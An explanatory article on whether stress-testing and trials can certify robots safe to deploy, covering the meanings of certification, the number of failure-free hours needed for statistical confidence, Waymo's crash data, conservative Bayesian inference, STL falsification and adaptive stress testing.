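# Can stress-testing certify that a robot is safe to deploy?

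## What does it mean to certify that a robot is fit to deploy?

Certifying a robot means that a responsible body formally states that it meets a set of requirements. For most industrial robots, the requirements have relied on keeping people away from the machine. Engineers program an arm to repeat a fixed motion, put a fence around it, and make sure it stops when someone opens the gate. Robot makers now want to sell machines that walk or roll among people and work out their own movements, so fences can't keep people safe from them. Some developers, test laboratories and start-ups propose instead to license a robot for deployment if it passes a set of hard trials, in simulation and on physical hardware. Many of these trials would be stress tests, in which engineers look for conditions that make the robot fail instead of sampling ordinary ones.

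Companies already sell parts of this layer. Antioch, a New York start-up, builds a simulated copy of a customer's machine, calibrates it against real data and runs thousands of scenarios in parallel. The Next Web's *Antioch raises $32m to test robots in simulation before they touch hardware* reports that the company calls this a verifier for physical AI, the industry's term for AI that controls machines. Its co-founder Harry Mellsop speaks of "faster, safer, and more reliable deployment" in SiliconANGLE's *Antioch raises $32M to move robot testing into simulation* (2026). To the Nines' *Robotics Environments for Building Physical Agents* describes a start-up's offer to run customers' robots on physical rigs and in matching simulations, and advertises "The independent gate before your fleet ships." The gate is still planned, and only the start-up's evaluation service is live. UL Solutions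 (2025), a testing company, has opened a laboratory in South Korea for robots that work in homes, shops, restaurants and schools. It offers "testing and certification services" to help manufacturers "pinpoint emerging hazards".

These are sales claims. The closest they come to evidence is a testimonial from a customer, Jason Mitura of Amazon's Ring, who says Antioch's simulations closely matched physical results, even in scenarios his team had held out of the calibration. Holding scenarios out is the right kind of check, but he gave no figures. Ring is also best known for doorbell cameras, so a good match there is little evidence that the simulations would be accurate for an arm that pushes a heavy box past somebody's shoulder.

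### An example, and the terms it needs

Suppose 100 two-armed mobile robots carry boxes among warehouse staff. Their controller is a trained policy, a program (usually a neural network) that turns sensor readings into actions. The operator's target is at most one serious injury per million operating hours. A serious injury is one that puts somebody in hospital, or worse, and an operating hour is one robot running for one hour. The fleet and the target are illustrative, and the target does not come from any law or standard.

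Amazon and the logistics firm GXO are among the clients for Digit, a humanoid robot made by the Oregon company Agility, according to USA Automation. But Agility's robots at an auto-parts factory were still working inside a Plexiglas cage when Mint covered the industry's trade show in June 2026. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to leave such cages within 18 months.

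Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks the robot against a written specification. If the specification requires the robot to stop within half a metre of detecting a person, for example, a tester measures the stopping distance. Validation checks whether the robot does what its users and bystanders need in its real setting. A robot can pass verification but fail validation if, for instance, it stops within the required distance but its cameras cannot see a worker crouching behind a pallet. Both checks depend on the operating domain, which is the set of places, tasks, people and conditions the robot is approved for. In the example, the domain would cover one building with its floors and lighting, boxes up to a stated weight, and trained staff, but not a visiting school class.

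Failure, a departure from the behaviour the designers intended, is also different from harm, which is injury to a person. A robot that drops a box in an empty aisle has failed without harming anyone, and one that behaves exactly as intended may still back someone into a shelf. How often failures lead to harm depends a good deal on the robot's body. If a heavy two-legged robot loses power, "it can fall over and crush you", the safety engineer Michele Silva told Mint. Dexmate, a Bay Area company, puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base to keep the robots from toppling.

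Acceptable risk is the expected harm that the people responsible have decided to tolerate for the benefits. Tests can help measure risk, but deciding to accept it is a value judgement. The way engineers score risk can hide that judgement. A common method, failure mode and effects analysis, multiplies ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, points out that a catastrophic failure rated 10, 1 and 1 gets the same score as a mild one rated 1, 1 and 10.

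The warehouse target needs the same scrutiny. If each robot runs 5,000 hours a year, roughly two shifts a day for six days a week, the fleet logs 500,000 hours a year. At exactly the target rate, that means one serious injury every two years on average. Operators and workers might disagree about whether that is acceptable. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Hyundai plans to put about 25,000 of Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoids on its production lines over the next few years. With the same hours and the same hypothetical injury rate, a fleet of that size would cause an average of 125 serious injuries a year.

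### Four things that "it passed" can mean

In the weakest sense, certifying a robot means confirming that it met a specification. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported that the tester TÜV Rheinland had certified Mornine, a humanoid, under European rules on machinery, radio equipment and cybersecurity. Its maker called it "the world's first humanoid robot certified in both hardware and software" under the EU framework. The machinery certificate covers safety, including functional safety, meaning that protective parts work when people need them. But a robot could meet all these requirements without anyone knowing how often it injures people in a busy aisle.

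"Certified" can mean even less than that. NVIDIA, the chip maker, calls a product "Halos Certified" after its own experts have inspected the product's documentation, mainly to check that the customer has correctly built in NVIDIA's Halos safety components. Outside agencies still have to certify the final system. The American accreditation body ANAB (2026) has accredited NVIDIA's laboratory as an inspection body, and it describes the evaluations as "a foundation for future certification activities". Accreditation matters because NVIDIA sells the components it inspects, and ANAB checks a laboratory's competence and impartiality. However, an accredited inspection of documents still does not test the robot.

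A pass can also mean that the robot performed well on average, which is what benchmarks measure. Robocurve, a start-up founded in 2026, scores AI models on real robots doing real tasks, and its founders complain in Y Combinator's *Robocurve* that laboratories otherwise evaluate their own systems. Independent scores would be useful to anybody buying a robot, but they are a poor guide to injuries. Suppose each robot in a warehouse fleet moves 60 boxes an hour with a success rate of 99.9%, which would be an excellent score. In a million operating hours, the fleet moves 60 million boxes and fails 60,000 times. It meets the target only if no more than one of those failures seriously injures someone, and the success rate doesn't measure how many do.

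A claim that the rate of harm is below a limit is much stronger. Whoever makes it has to specify the harmful event, the unit of exposure (hours, miles, boxes), the conditions, the limit, and the level of confidence the data support. None of the sales claims quoted above takes this form.

Finally, a pass can mean that the robot is safe enough for a particular site. This claim requires a limit on the rate of harm, evidence that the limit holds in that building with those people, and somebody with the authority to accept the remaining risk on behalf of those who bear it. A rate measured in a warehouse with wide aisles and experienced staff may not hold in one with narrow aisles and temporary workers. Deployment requires this claim, and a laboratory that has never seen the site cannot establish it alone. When a vendor calls a test a "gate", the buyer should ask which of the four claims a pass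 would support. It will probably be average performance or conformity to a specification.

### Why a trained policy is harder to certify than a programmed arm

Many neural networks return the same output for the same input once training has stopped. The industry's common contrast between "deterministic" traditional robots, which follow fixed rules, and "probabilistic" humanoids that run on AI is therefore slightly inaccurate, and it does not explain why the humanoids are hard to certify. Mint's article draws this contrast, and *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* (Hsu, 2026) similarly argues that existing safety frameworks suit deterministic systems in controlled environments. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that the adaptation of standards lags behind the technology.

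An engineer can specify the path of a welding arm and check the arm against it, but nobody can write down everything that "carry boxes without hurting anyone" requires. A tester therefore often has no complete list of right answers to compare the robot with. *Testing Service Robots in the Field* (Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger) identifies this as a central problem of testing robots that work in uncertain surroundings. For the caged arm, one crude requirement covers most of what safety demands, which is that nobody be inside the cage while the arm moves. The warehouse robots can't be held to that requirement because their job involves sharing the floor with people.

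There are also too many possible inputs to test them all. If a warehouse scene is described by only fifteen features, such as the lighting, the size of the box and the position of the nearest person, and each feature has ten possible settings, there are 10^15 possible scenes. At a minute per scene, ten thousand simulators running in parallel would need about 190,000 years. Testers of ordinary software avoid this problem by sorting inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and testing one member of each. The developers whom Ortega and colleagues studied did the same with their robot. This shortcut is riskier with a trained policy, because small differences between inputs can matter in ways that no engineer chose. Kolhar, who works on testing at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, gives the examples of a different floor texture and an object at an unfamiliar angle.

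Retraining adds a third difficulty. A developer who retrains a policy to fix its grip on wet cardboard may also change how it moves near people, because the same network weights govern both. The earlier pass therefore applies only to the earlier policy. Repeating the trials is slow. The start-up in Y Combinator's *One Robot* describes a loop of setting up a scene, running trials and resetting. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to rely on old results for a new policy. A meaningful certificate has to name the software version it covers, and if a robot goes on learning after delivery, that version is soon replaced.

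How serious these problems are depends on the robot. Kolhar thinks conventional testing works reasonably well for robots that a person steers remotely or that imitate recorded demonstrations, provided testers also probe beyond the demonstrations. For robots that learn by trial and error, he thinks listing test cases stops working, and he wants statistical coverage and formal guarantees about what the policy must never do. He also objects to treating safety testing as "a final gate before launch", because the design choices that made the robot hard to test are already in place by then. That is a good argument against relying on a gate alone, but it leaves open whether a gate combined with careful design could still stop an unsafe robot.

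### The usual sequence of tests

Developers generally begin in simulation because real-world testing is "expensive, slow, and difficult to reproduce" (NVIDIA, *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*). They run the robot's software in a virtual copy of the workplace. *Parallax Worlds raises funding for hyper-realistic digital twins to test robots* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that the company, which sells such copies for stress-testing, can build one from a phone video of a factory. But MazraehKhatiri (2026) warns that simulated tests often fail to represent real conditions.

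Developers next test the physical robot in a laboratory. Hyundai has built a centre in Georgia that imitates its production sites, and Atlas trains there before it goes to a factory floor. Sharon Aluma, a product manager at Boston Dynamics, describes a laboratory where the company's Stretch robots unload freight in replicas of customers' warehouses. Smaller firms improvise their test sites; Mellsop says in The Robot Report's *Antioch raises pre-seed funding to accelerate AI robotics testing* (2025) that some teams rent Airbnbs to test household robots overnight.

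In a supervised field trial, a robot operates in a real workplace while its developers watch. Ortega and colleagues give a rare detailed account of a ten-month trial of the Kelo AD, a mobile robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet lamps and has to switch them off near people. Two or three times a week, the developers held exploratory sessions without a formal plan, in which one of them tried to find ways to break the robot. These sessions turned up corner cases that the risk assessment could have missed. Once a feature was stable, the team ran endurance tests full-time for a week, using written test cases that grew gradually harder. The robot first had to detect a person while standing still, then while moving, and eventually had to complete whole disinfection runs.

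The Kelo team's experience also shows how sparse test records can be. The team had built a tool to link requirements, risks, bugs and test runs, which would give a certifier just the record they would want. The developers used it only occasionally, because annotating each run took more time than such a small team could spare.

Limited release is the last stage before general use. The operator starts with a few robots or a few tasks, monitors them, and allows more as experience builds up. Hyundai plans to introduce Atlas this way. The robots are to begin by preparing materials and sorting parts, move to assembly by 2030, and take on heavier work over time. In the warehouse, a cautious operator might run ten robots for 90 days at 16 hours a day. If nobody got hurt, the operator would have a clean record of 14,400 operating hours, about one seventieth of the million hours in which the target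 allows one serious injury.

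## How many real-world trials would show that a robot is safe?

A record of 14,400 hours without an injury sounds reassuring, but it is compatible with an injury rate about 200 times the warehouse target. To see why, suppose that a robot fails in a share p of its trials and that the outcome of one trial does not affect the next. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of p runs enough trials that a robot this bad would rarely get through them all. "Rarely" usually means at most 5% of the time, which corresponds to a confidence level C of 95%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

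n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the tester needs about 3/p clean trials. Showing that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 clean trials. The same arithmetic works for hours and miles, so 14,400 hours without an injury rule out only rates above roughly 208 injuries per million hours.

The warehouse target was one serious injury per million hours. To show that the fleet meets this target, the robots must run for 3 million hours without a serious injury. A hundred robots running day and night log 876,000 hours a year, so they would need 3.4 years. On the two-shift schedule, each robot runs 5,000 hours a year, and the fleet would need six years.

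### What a pass means, and what a failure costs

The 95% confidence level means that a robot that fails at least 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. It does not mean that a robot that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that also depends on what share of the robots people submit are bad. The guarantee also fails if the developer can retake the test and report only the pass. A robot that fails exactly 1% of the time has a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once in fourteen attempts, so a certifier needs to know about every attempt.

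A test that allows some failures needs more trials. The tester adds up the chances of seeing each number of failures from zero to the maximum allowed, then finds the number of trials, n, at which the sum falls to 5%. Allowing one failure raises the requirement from about 3/p trials to about 4.7/p.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed, as a multiple of 1/p | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Hours to show the warehouse target | Years for 100 robots, day and night |
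|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 299 | 3.0 million | 3.4 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 473 | 4.7 million | 5.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 628 | 6.3 million | 7.2 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 773 | 7.8 million | 8.9 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Moving down a row after each failure gives a bad robot extra chances to pass and raises the error rate above 5%.

The zero-failure test also fails many robots that meet the target. A fleet that exactly meets the warehouse target has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million hours without an injury, and a fleet with half the target injury rate has a 22% chance. Even a fleet ten times safer than the target would fail about a quarter of the time. To be likely to pass, a developer therefore needs either a robot much safer than the target or a test long enough to allow for several injuries.

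It takes less time to show that a robot is dangerous. If the fleet's true rate were ten serious injuries per million hours, the first would come after about six weeks of round-the-clock work, on average. But the trial would reveal the danger only after someone had been seriously injured. A larger fleet would log hours faster, but more robots would be at work before the trial was complete. On the same two-shift schedule, Hyundai's planned Atlas fleet would log 3 million hours in nine days, but the company would already have deployed all 25,000 robots.

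These estimates assume that the trials resemble the robot's future work, that the robot does not change, and that someone notices every failure. They also assume that the trials are independent, which is doubtful for a fleet. A hundred robots running the same policy share its weaknesses, and if none of them encounters a forklift carrying a mirror during the trial, the hundredfold increase in hours won't show how they would react to one.

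### When failures are common enough to count

Robots fail at everyday tasks often enough that a tester can estimate the failure rate directly. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, called exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation. Suppose a robot succeeds in k of n runs. The lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate at which k or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time.

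In an example from NVIDIA, a policy that succeeds in 90% of 70 runs could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 runs, the interval shrinks to between 88.0% and 91.8%. It takes roughly fifteen times as many runs to make the interval about a quarter as wide, because precision improves only with the square root of the number of runs. NVIDIA adds that most published benchmarks use too few runs to tell two policies apart. The zero-failure bound is a one-sided version of the same interval, which assigns the whole 5% chance of error to underestimating the failure rate.

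In the larger example, the policy failed about 103 times, and the interval puts its failure rate at 10%, give or take about a fifth of that. A tester needs to see about a hundred failures to estimate any failure rate this precisely, even a very low one, whether the failures are dropped boxes or deaths. A robotics laboratory can produce a hundred dropped boxes in a week.

### When failures have to be extremely rare

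Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software whose failure could kill people, such as an aircraft's controls. They used a typical requirement that the probability of failure during a ten-hour mission be no more than one in a billion (10^-9). A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

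Developers could instead fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward, but this would still take too much testing. Statisticians call such projections reliability growth models. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to 0.08% over six bug fixes. In the fitted curve, each fix cuts the failure rate to about a quarter, so each new bug takes about four times as long to show up as the one before. To reach the aviation requirement, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last of them alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to find. For the other five programs in the experiment, the corresponding estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

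The projection also assumes that every repair works and introduces no new faults, which is optimistic for a retrained policy. A developer who doesn't rely on the projection has to restart the count of failure-free hours after each fix, because the earlier hours tested a different program.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives new inputs only once a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, a tester can gather the required experience in about 16 months. This doesn't work for robots on a physical test floor, because a robot's controller acts many times a second and gravity limits how fast the robot can fall.

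Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. If the assessor starts with almost no opinion and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance that the next s hours will also be failure-free is about t/(t + s). After 3 million failure-free hours in the warehouse, the chance of another 3 million is therefore only about even. To be confident of a billion failure-free hours, an assessor has to either observe a comparable period or start with strong beliefs about the robot's reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any available evidence could justify beliefs that strong.

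The warehouse target is about 10,000 times less demanding than the aviation one, and Butler and Finelli would class it as moderate reliability. Testing for it is possible but slow and expensive, and the operator cannot finish testing at a reasonable cost before deploying the robots.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock found that test-driving could not prove self-driving cars safe before their release. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require data from 96 deaths. At the human rate,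 that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, so showing that the cars cause no more of them than human drivers do would take only a few million miles without one.

Google's self-driving fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Its successor, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, almost the distance Kalra and Paddock asked for. Those miles settle a good deal about injuries, but they don't settle the question of deaths, because some deaths occurred during them.

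Waymo's cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 95% lower. Based on the published figures, Waymo's cars had about three of these crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small count, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, 8.8, is less than a sixth of 58.

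Waymo chose the benchmark and its staff did the analysis, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides one, using a different method. Companies have to report even trivial bumps to the federal regulator, whereas human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. In 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, they counted 64 such crashes for Waymo, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. These judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

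One objection to the injury figures is that robotaxis are often empty. In Zipper (2026), *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a robotaxi should do a third as much harm to its occupants as an ordinary taxi because it carries a third as many people. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample were empty, and agree that this lowers the injury rate. It probably explains part of the difference between their 68% and 81%. But it can't explain most of Waymo's advantage. The 68% includes crashes that only damaged property, and Waymo reports a similarly large fall (82%) in crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, which happens whether or not anyone is in the taxi.

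#### Deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. According to Zipper, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million driverless miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. The rate is one fatal crash per 64 million miles. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divides the miles by the deaths and gets a worse rate than that of American drivers, who cover around 80 million miles per death.

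This calculation is only weak evidence. With two events, the exact 95% interval runs from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million, so the fleet could be several times more dangerous than human drivers or several times safer. The comparison also counts deaths for human drivers but crashes for Waymo's cars. A crash between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while a crash between a Waymo and a human driver involves only one Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted every vehicle involved and found that human drivers were in a fatal crash about once per 45 million miles on city streets. Waymo's record looks slightly better than average by that benchmark instead of slightly worse, and there isn't enough data to tell which is safer if the answer depends on how crashes are counted.

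Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in their sample, but this is also weak evidence. Human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so a fleet only as safe as they are would still have none about a third of the time.

Waymo concedes that it has too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately, so it combines them with serious injuries. This is reasonable if the two rates rise and fall together. But a system could avoid most crashes that cause serious injuries and still have a rare fault that kills people, and that fault would take longer to show up in the combined figure. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will be possible at about 2 billion miles. Human drivers would cause some 22 deaths over that distance, so if a fleet caused far fewer, the difference would be clear.

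#### Cities

A large total can also include little evidence about any one place. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers. That figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, and its exact interval runs from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. The early result appears to have been noise. Waymo has since driven 21.1 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

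Good results from small samples deserve the same suspicion. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark after 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have about 1.9 such crashes on average over that distance, and about 15% of the time they would have none. A city official in Atlanta who wanted evidence about serious injuries would have to rely on the results from Phoenix and San Francisco and argue that Atlanta's streets are similar enough.

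#### Software

Waymo's cars have also changed over time. The company pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too little data in each group. It points out that recent miles dominate the total and that it evaluates every release before putting it on the road. Koopman, however, thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since a bad release could make the fleet dangerous overnight.

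Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimates that Waymo's fleet drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to mid-March 2026, or about 14 million a month. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles by Waymo's benchmark, so by the rule of 3/p a new release would need about 14 million miles without one, or a month's driving, to show that it does better. For fatal crashes, at the rate in the IIHS data, it would need about 136 million miles without one, or nine to ten months. Resetting the count at each major release, as Koopman proposes, is therefore practical for serious crashes, at least for a company of Waymo's size that keeps each major release for longer than a month. For fatal crashes, it would postpone an answer for as long as the company keeps making major updates.

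The warehouse operator is in a far worse position. With 100 robots, each reset costs 3.4 years.

#### How far the record reaches

Experts who disagree about Waymo's safety are often answering different questions. Koopman has written that Waymo's claims are overstated and that it will take years to learn the net effect on safety at scale. He is right that it will take years if "safety" means deaths, but the evidence on injuries is already strong in the cities where Waymo operates. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan told Zipper that researchers lack the raw data to judge. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that anyone can download the crash data, and that independent reviewers who check Waymo's reports have occasionally found errors in them. This seems a fair answer on crashes, but it does less to address Liu's wish for controlled experiments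 that vary the weather and the road.

People also disagree about which human drivers to use as the benchmark. The group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's licensed taxi and ride-hailing drivers and concluded that Waymo had a higher rate of serious and fatal crashes. Miller (2026) says that conclusion is wrong. Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare it with professional drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Waymo's own benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it shows that the cars are safer than the current mix of drivers, but not how they compare with a sober professional.

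None of this evidence applies to other companies. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a rate, and according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), inconsistent reporting leaves the industry without a common measure. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but says the federal reporting system could not keep track of a large expansion. Makers of warehouse robots and humanoids would have to start publishing their operating hours before outsiders could calculate rates for them.

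### What earlier evidence can save

The calculations so far assume that nothing is known about the robot before the trials, but its developers usually know something. They may have tested the emergency stop separately, for instance, or have years of experience with a similar machine. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, 2019) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference to take such knowledge into account without giving it too much weight.

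In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor has to state a full prior distribution, or how likely every possible failure rate is before the test. Few people can do this honestly, and a prior chosen for convenience can bias the result. The conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is no higher than one injury per 10 million hours." Many distributions fit that statement. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the robot after the test, so any error from the missing detail is on the safe side.

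For a clean test, the least favourable distribution is simple. Call the target rate p, the better rate that the assessor believes in ε, and the assessor's confidence in it θ. All of the favourable belief sits exactly at ε, the worst rate that still fits the statement. The rest sits just above p, where a robot misses the target but has the best chance of getting through the test unnoticed. After T clean hours, the confidence that the robot meets the target is at least

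θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT))

In the warehouse, p is one injury per million hours. If the assessor is 90% sure that the true rate is at most a tenth of that, 830,000 clean hours raise the confidence in the target to 95%. A hundred robots could log them in just over 11 months of round-the-clock work, instead of 3.4 years. But if the assessor is only 50% sure, the requirement becomes 3.3 million hours, which is longer than the test with no prior at all. (The two kinds of 95% are not quite the same. The Bayesian figure is a degree of belief about this robot, and the earlier one describes how often a test misleads.)

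The saving in test hours depends heavily on the test producing no injuries. After one injury, the assessor also needs to set a lowest believable failure rate. Without it, the least favourable distribution puts the optimistic belief at a rate of exactly zero, which a single injury rules out, and no number of injury-free hours afterwards can restore that belief. If the lowest believable rate is one injury per 100 million hours, the assessor who started out 90% sure needs 5.4 million hours in total, compared with 4.7 million for the ordinary test with one failure.

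The method can cut testing time by almost three quarters, but only for an assessor who is already nearly convinced, and a clean test cannot show whether that conviction was reasonable. An assessor who starts 95% sure needs no test at all, so all of the confidence comes from the starting belief. Starting at 90% may be easy to defend for a protective stop with a simple specification and a long service record. It is hard to say what would justify that figure for a newly trained policy that decides how to move around people. The maker has an obvious interest in a high figure, and the people working beside the robots could be hurt if it is too high.

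## How does stress-testing find failures that ordinary trials miss?

For nearly all of the warehouse trial's 3 million hours, the robots would carry boxes down clear aisles, past people who kept out of their way, and the operator would learn little from each hour. In a stress test, an engineer, or more often a search program, makes the boxes heavier, the floor slicker and the workers less attentive until the robot fails. This usually happens in simulation, where nobody gets hurt.

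People stress-test robots for different reasons, which are often confused. An engineer may want a single failure, to find its cause and fix it. An operator may want a map of the conditions in which the robot fails, to keep it out of them. A certifier needs the failure rate, because the warehouse target limits that rate. Most stress-testing methods don't produce one. If a program finds 40 ways to make a robot hit somebody, all 40 are possible, but they might happen every day or once a century.

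### Scoring near misses

Searching blindly for a rare failure is no faster than waiting for one to occur. A faster search needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. In a method called falsification, the tester writes the requirement as a formula, scores each run by the margin by which it satisfied the formula, and has a program look for the run with the lowest score.

These formulas are usually written in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how measured quantities may change over time. According to slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America, the language comes from a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic, and the scoring from a 2006 paper by Fainekos and Pappas. Engineers call the score robustness, but "margin" is plainer. Suppose the robot must always stay more than half a metre from any person. If it comes no closer than 0.8 metres during a run, the margin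 is 0.3. If it comes within 0.52 metres, the margin is 0.02. A negative margin means that the robot broke the rule. A pass-or-fail test would treat the first two runs alike. A search program would start from the second, shift the worker's path by a few centimetres or dim the lights, and keep whatever changes reduce the margin.

Engineers build longer rules from a few operations. "Always" takes the lowest margin over a period and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two margins, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. Consider a rule that whenever a person is within one metre, the robot must slow to below 0.1 metres per second within half a second:

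always (distance < 1 → within 0.5 s, speed < 0.1)

"If A, then B" is the same as "not A, or B". The margin at each moment is therefore the higher of two numbers: the distance minus 1, and 0.1 minus the lowest speed in the next half second. If a person is 0.7 metres away and the robot slows to 0.06, the numbers are −0.3 and 0.04, so the margin is 0.04 and the robot has kept the rule. If it slows only to 0.3, the numbers are −0.3 and −0.2, so the margin is −0.2 and the robot has broken the rule. The margin for the whole run is the lowest margin at any moment.

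This rule compares a distance with a speed, so the margin depends on the units. If the tester measured speed in centimetres per second, the 0.04 would become 4, and a narrow pass would look like a comfortable one. Testers have to use judgement to rescale the quantities, and their choices affect where the search looks. The margin is also hard to minimise. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that the nested minimums and maximums, along with the complexity of the simulator, generally give it kinks and many separate low points. A program that only follows the slope downhill can get stuck, so testers mostly use optimisers that work by organised trial and error. *ARCH-COMP 2026* (Khandait, 2026) reports on a regular competition in which developers compare such tools.

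A formula with a score could be useful to certifiers as well as developers. Sanano, An and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-SMART*, propose that regulators write their own safety rules in STL and check them against recorded runs of a mobile robot, without needing to inspect its policy. The vendor then couldn't choose what counted as a pass. The simulation tool *SPECOLA* (2026) uses margins to distinguish between policies with the same success rate and to catch behaviour that a success criterion ignores, such as a robot freezing partway through a task. The tool takes only one reading per action, so it could miss a very brief contact. It also reads positions directly from the simulator, whereas a tester on a real floor would have to measure them.

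#### A humanoid's controller

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Generalist Robots with Situation Calculus and STL Falsification*, applied the method to GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA model that controls humanoids from instructions in ordinary language. A robot controlled this way has no single requirement to test, because every instruction creates a new one. The researchers therefore wrote logical rules for a simulated set of eight household objects. For example, bread can go on a plate, but a plate can't go on bread, and nothing can go into a closed microwave. A program used the rules to generate instructions, discard the impossible ones and translate the rest into STL. Among the longest instructions it generated, only 345 of the 4,279 grammatical ones were possible to carry out.

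The robot tests used only the simplest instructions, which gave 25 combinations of a task and a starting scene. For each combination, an optimiser varied the exact starting positions to lower the margin, trying at most five scenarios. GR00T failed in 22 of the 25, each time in a single iteration of the search. In one case it could not pick up an apple it was supposed to put in a drawer, and in another it could not open a microwave.

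When failures are this common, a few ordinary trials would probably find them too, so the result is better evidence about GR00T N1.5 than about the search. The three combinations that passed show very little, because five clean runs would rule out only failure rates above 45% even if they had been picked at random rather than by an optimiser. All the failures were unfinished tasks in simulation, and none of them measured danger to a person.

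### Looking for the likeliest failure

The run with the lowest margin may be unrealistic. For example, a program that controls a simulated worker might make him sprint backwards into the robot, and the developer would learn nothing from the collision. Adaptive stress testing therefore searches for the most probable failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated the method on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system, searching for the most likely ways two aircraft could nearly collide.

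A learning algorithm controls everything around the robot. At each time step, it chooses a disturbance, such as the worker's next movement or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator moves the robot accordingly, then returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as

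maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

where s stands for the state of the scene at each step, a for the disturbance, and E for the set of states that count as failures. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. The tester can therefore score the algorithm step by step, with a penalty for each unlikely disturbance and a much larger one for ending a run without a failure. The algorithm learns which small, plausible disturbances add up to an accident. It treats the robot's software as a sealed box, which suits a neural network that nobody can read line by line. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) carried the method over to self-driving cars and found that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, turned up likelier failures than an older tree-search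 method, and did so more efficiently.

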